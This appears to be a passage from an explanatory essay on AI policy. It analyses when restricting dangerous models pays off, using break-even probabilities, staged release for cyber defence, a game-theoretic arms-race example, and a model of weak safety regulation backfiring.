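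Dangerous abilities can also have defensive uses. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers break in, but it also helps defenders repair the flaws first. If wide release of a dangerous model would do 19 units of damage but help defenders prevent 10, B falls to 9 and the break-even probability doubles to 10%. But repairs take time, and attackers may need only one flaw. Giving defenders access first, as OpenAI planned to do with Astra's advanced cyber functions, provides much of the protection while helping fewer attackers. The defensive argument therefore supports staged release better than it supports release to everyone at once.

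Others argue that restriction achieves little because rivals will not slow down. As the section on AI research explained, this can reduce B so much that a pause no longer seems worthwhile. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes how the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used this argument against a proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The institute noted that soon after the proposal, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The paper uses game theory to show that a moratorium is in a country's own interest under certain conditions.

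For example, suppose two countries can each build a system that has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and that a disaster would cost each country 100. If a system is worth 5 to its builder, neither country should build, whatever the other does, because building adds at least 9 to its own expected loss. If a system is worth 15, each country gains by building, whatever the other does. Both then build, and each has a net expected loss of 4, although they would have lost nothing if neither had built.

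Now suppose new evidence raises the chance of disaster from 10% to 20%. Building then adds at least 16 to a country's expected loss, which is more than the 15 it gains, so both countries stop out of self-interest. Evidence of danger can therefore change what rivals do, if they see and believe it. This gives a developer or government a reason to share such evidence with competitors, which a calculation that treats competitors' behaviour as fixed would miss.

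A badly placed rule may increase the danger. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a company that develops a general-purpose system and another that adapts it for customers. Both invest in safety and share the revenue. If the law sets a weak safety minimum only for the second company, the first can cut its safety spending and rely on the second to reach the minimum.

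In an example using the simplest model and an equal split of revenue, each company adds one unit of safety when there is no law, for a total of 2. If the law sets a minimum of 1.8 for the second company alone, the first adds nothing and the total falls to 1.8. If the law also requires 1.1 from the first company and raises the final minimum to 2.2, the product is safer and both companies earn more than they did without a law. Each would have been willing to invest more in safety if it could have relied on the other to do the same. B is negative for the weaker rule because the restriction causes harm that would not otherwise have happened, so no amount of evidence of danger would justify it.

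Finally, the people who set thresholds may not weigh the costs as society would. When a regulator approves a harmful drug, the victims and the decision are easy to identify, but patients who would have recovered with an effective drug it refused usually never find out. In the publishing example, a regulator who counts only a tenth of A would use a break-even probability of about 0.5%, while society would choose 5%.

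The same bias may be weaker in AI regulation, or even run the other way, although critics of AI regulation expect it there too. A new drug can't be sold until the FDA approves it, so the agency is clearly responsible for any harm the drug does. Most AI models are released without government permission, so officials can more easily avoid blame for a disaster. The main losers from a strict AI rule are large companies that know exactly what it costs them and have the resources to complain. The future victims of a dangerous model don't know who they are, like patients who never receive an effective drug.
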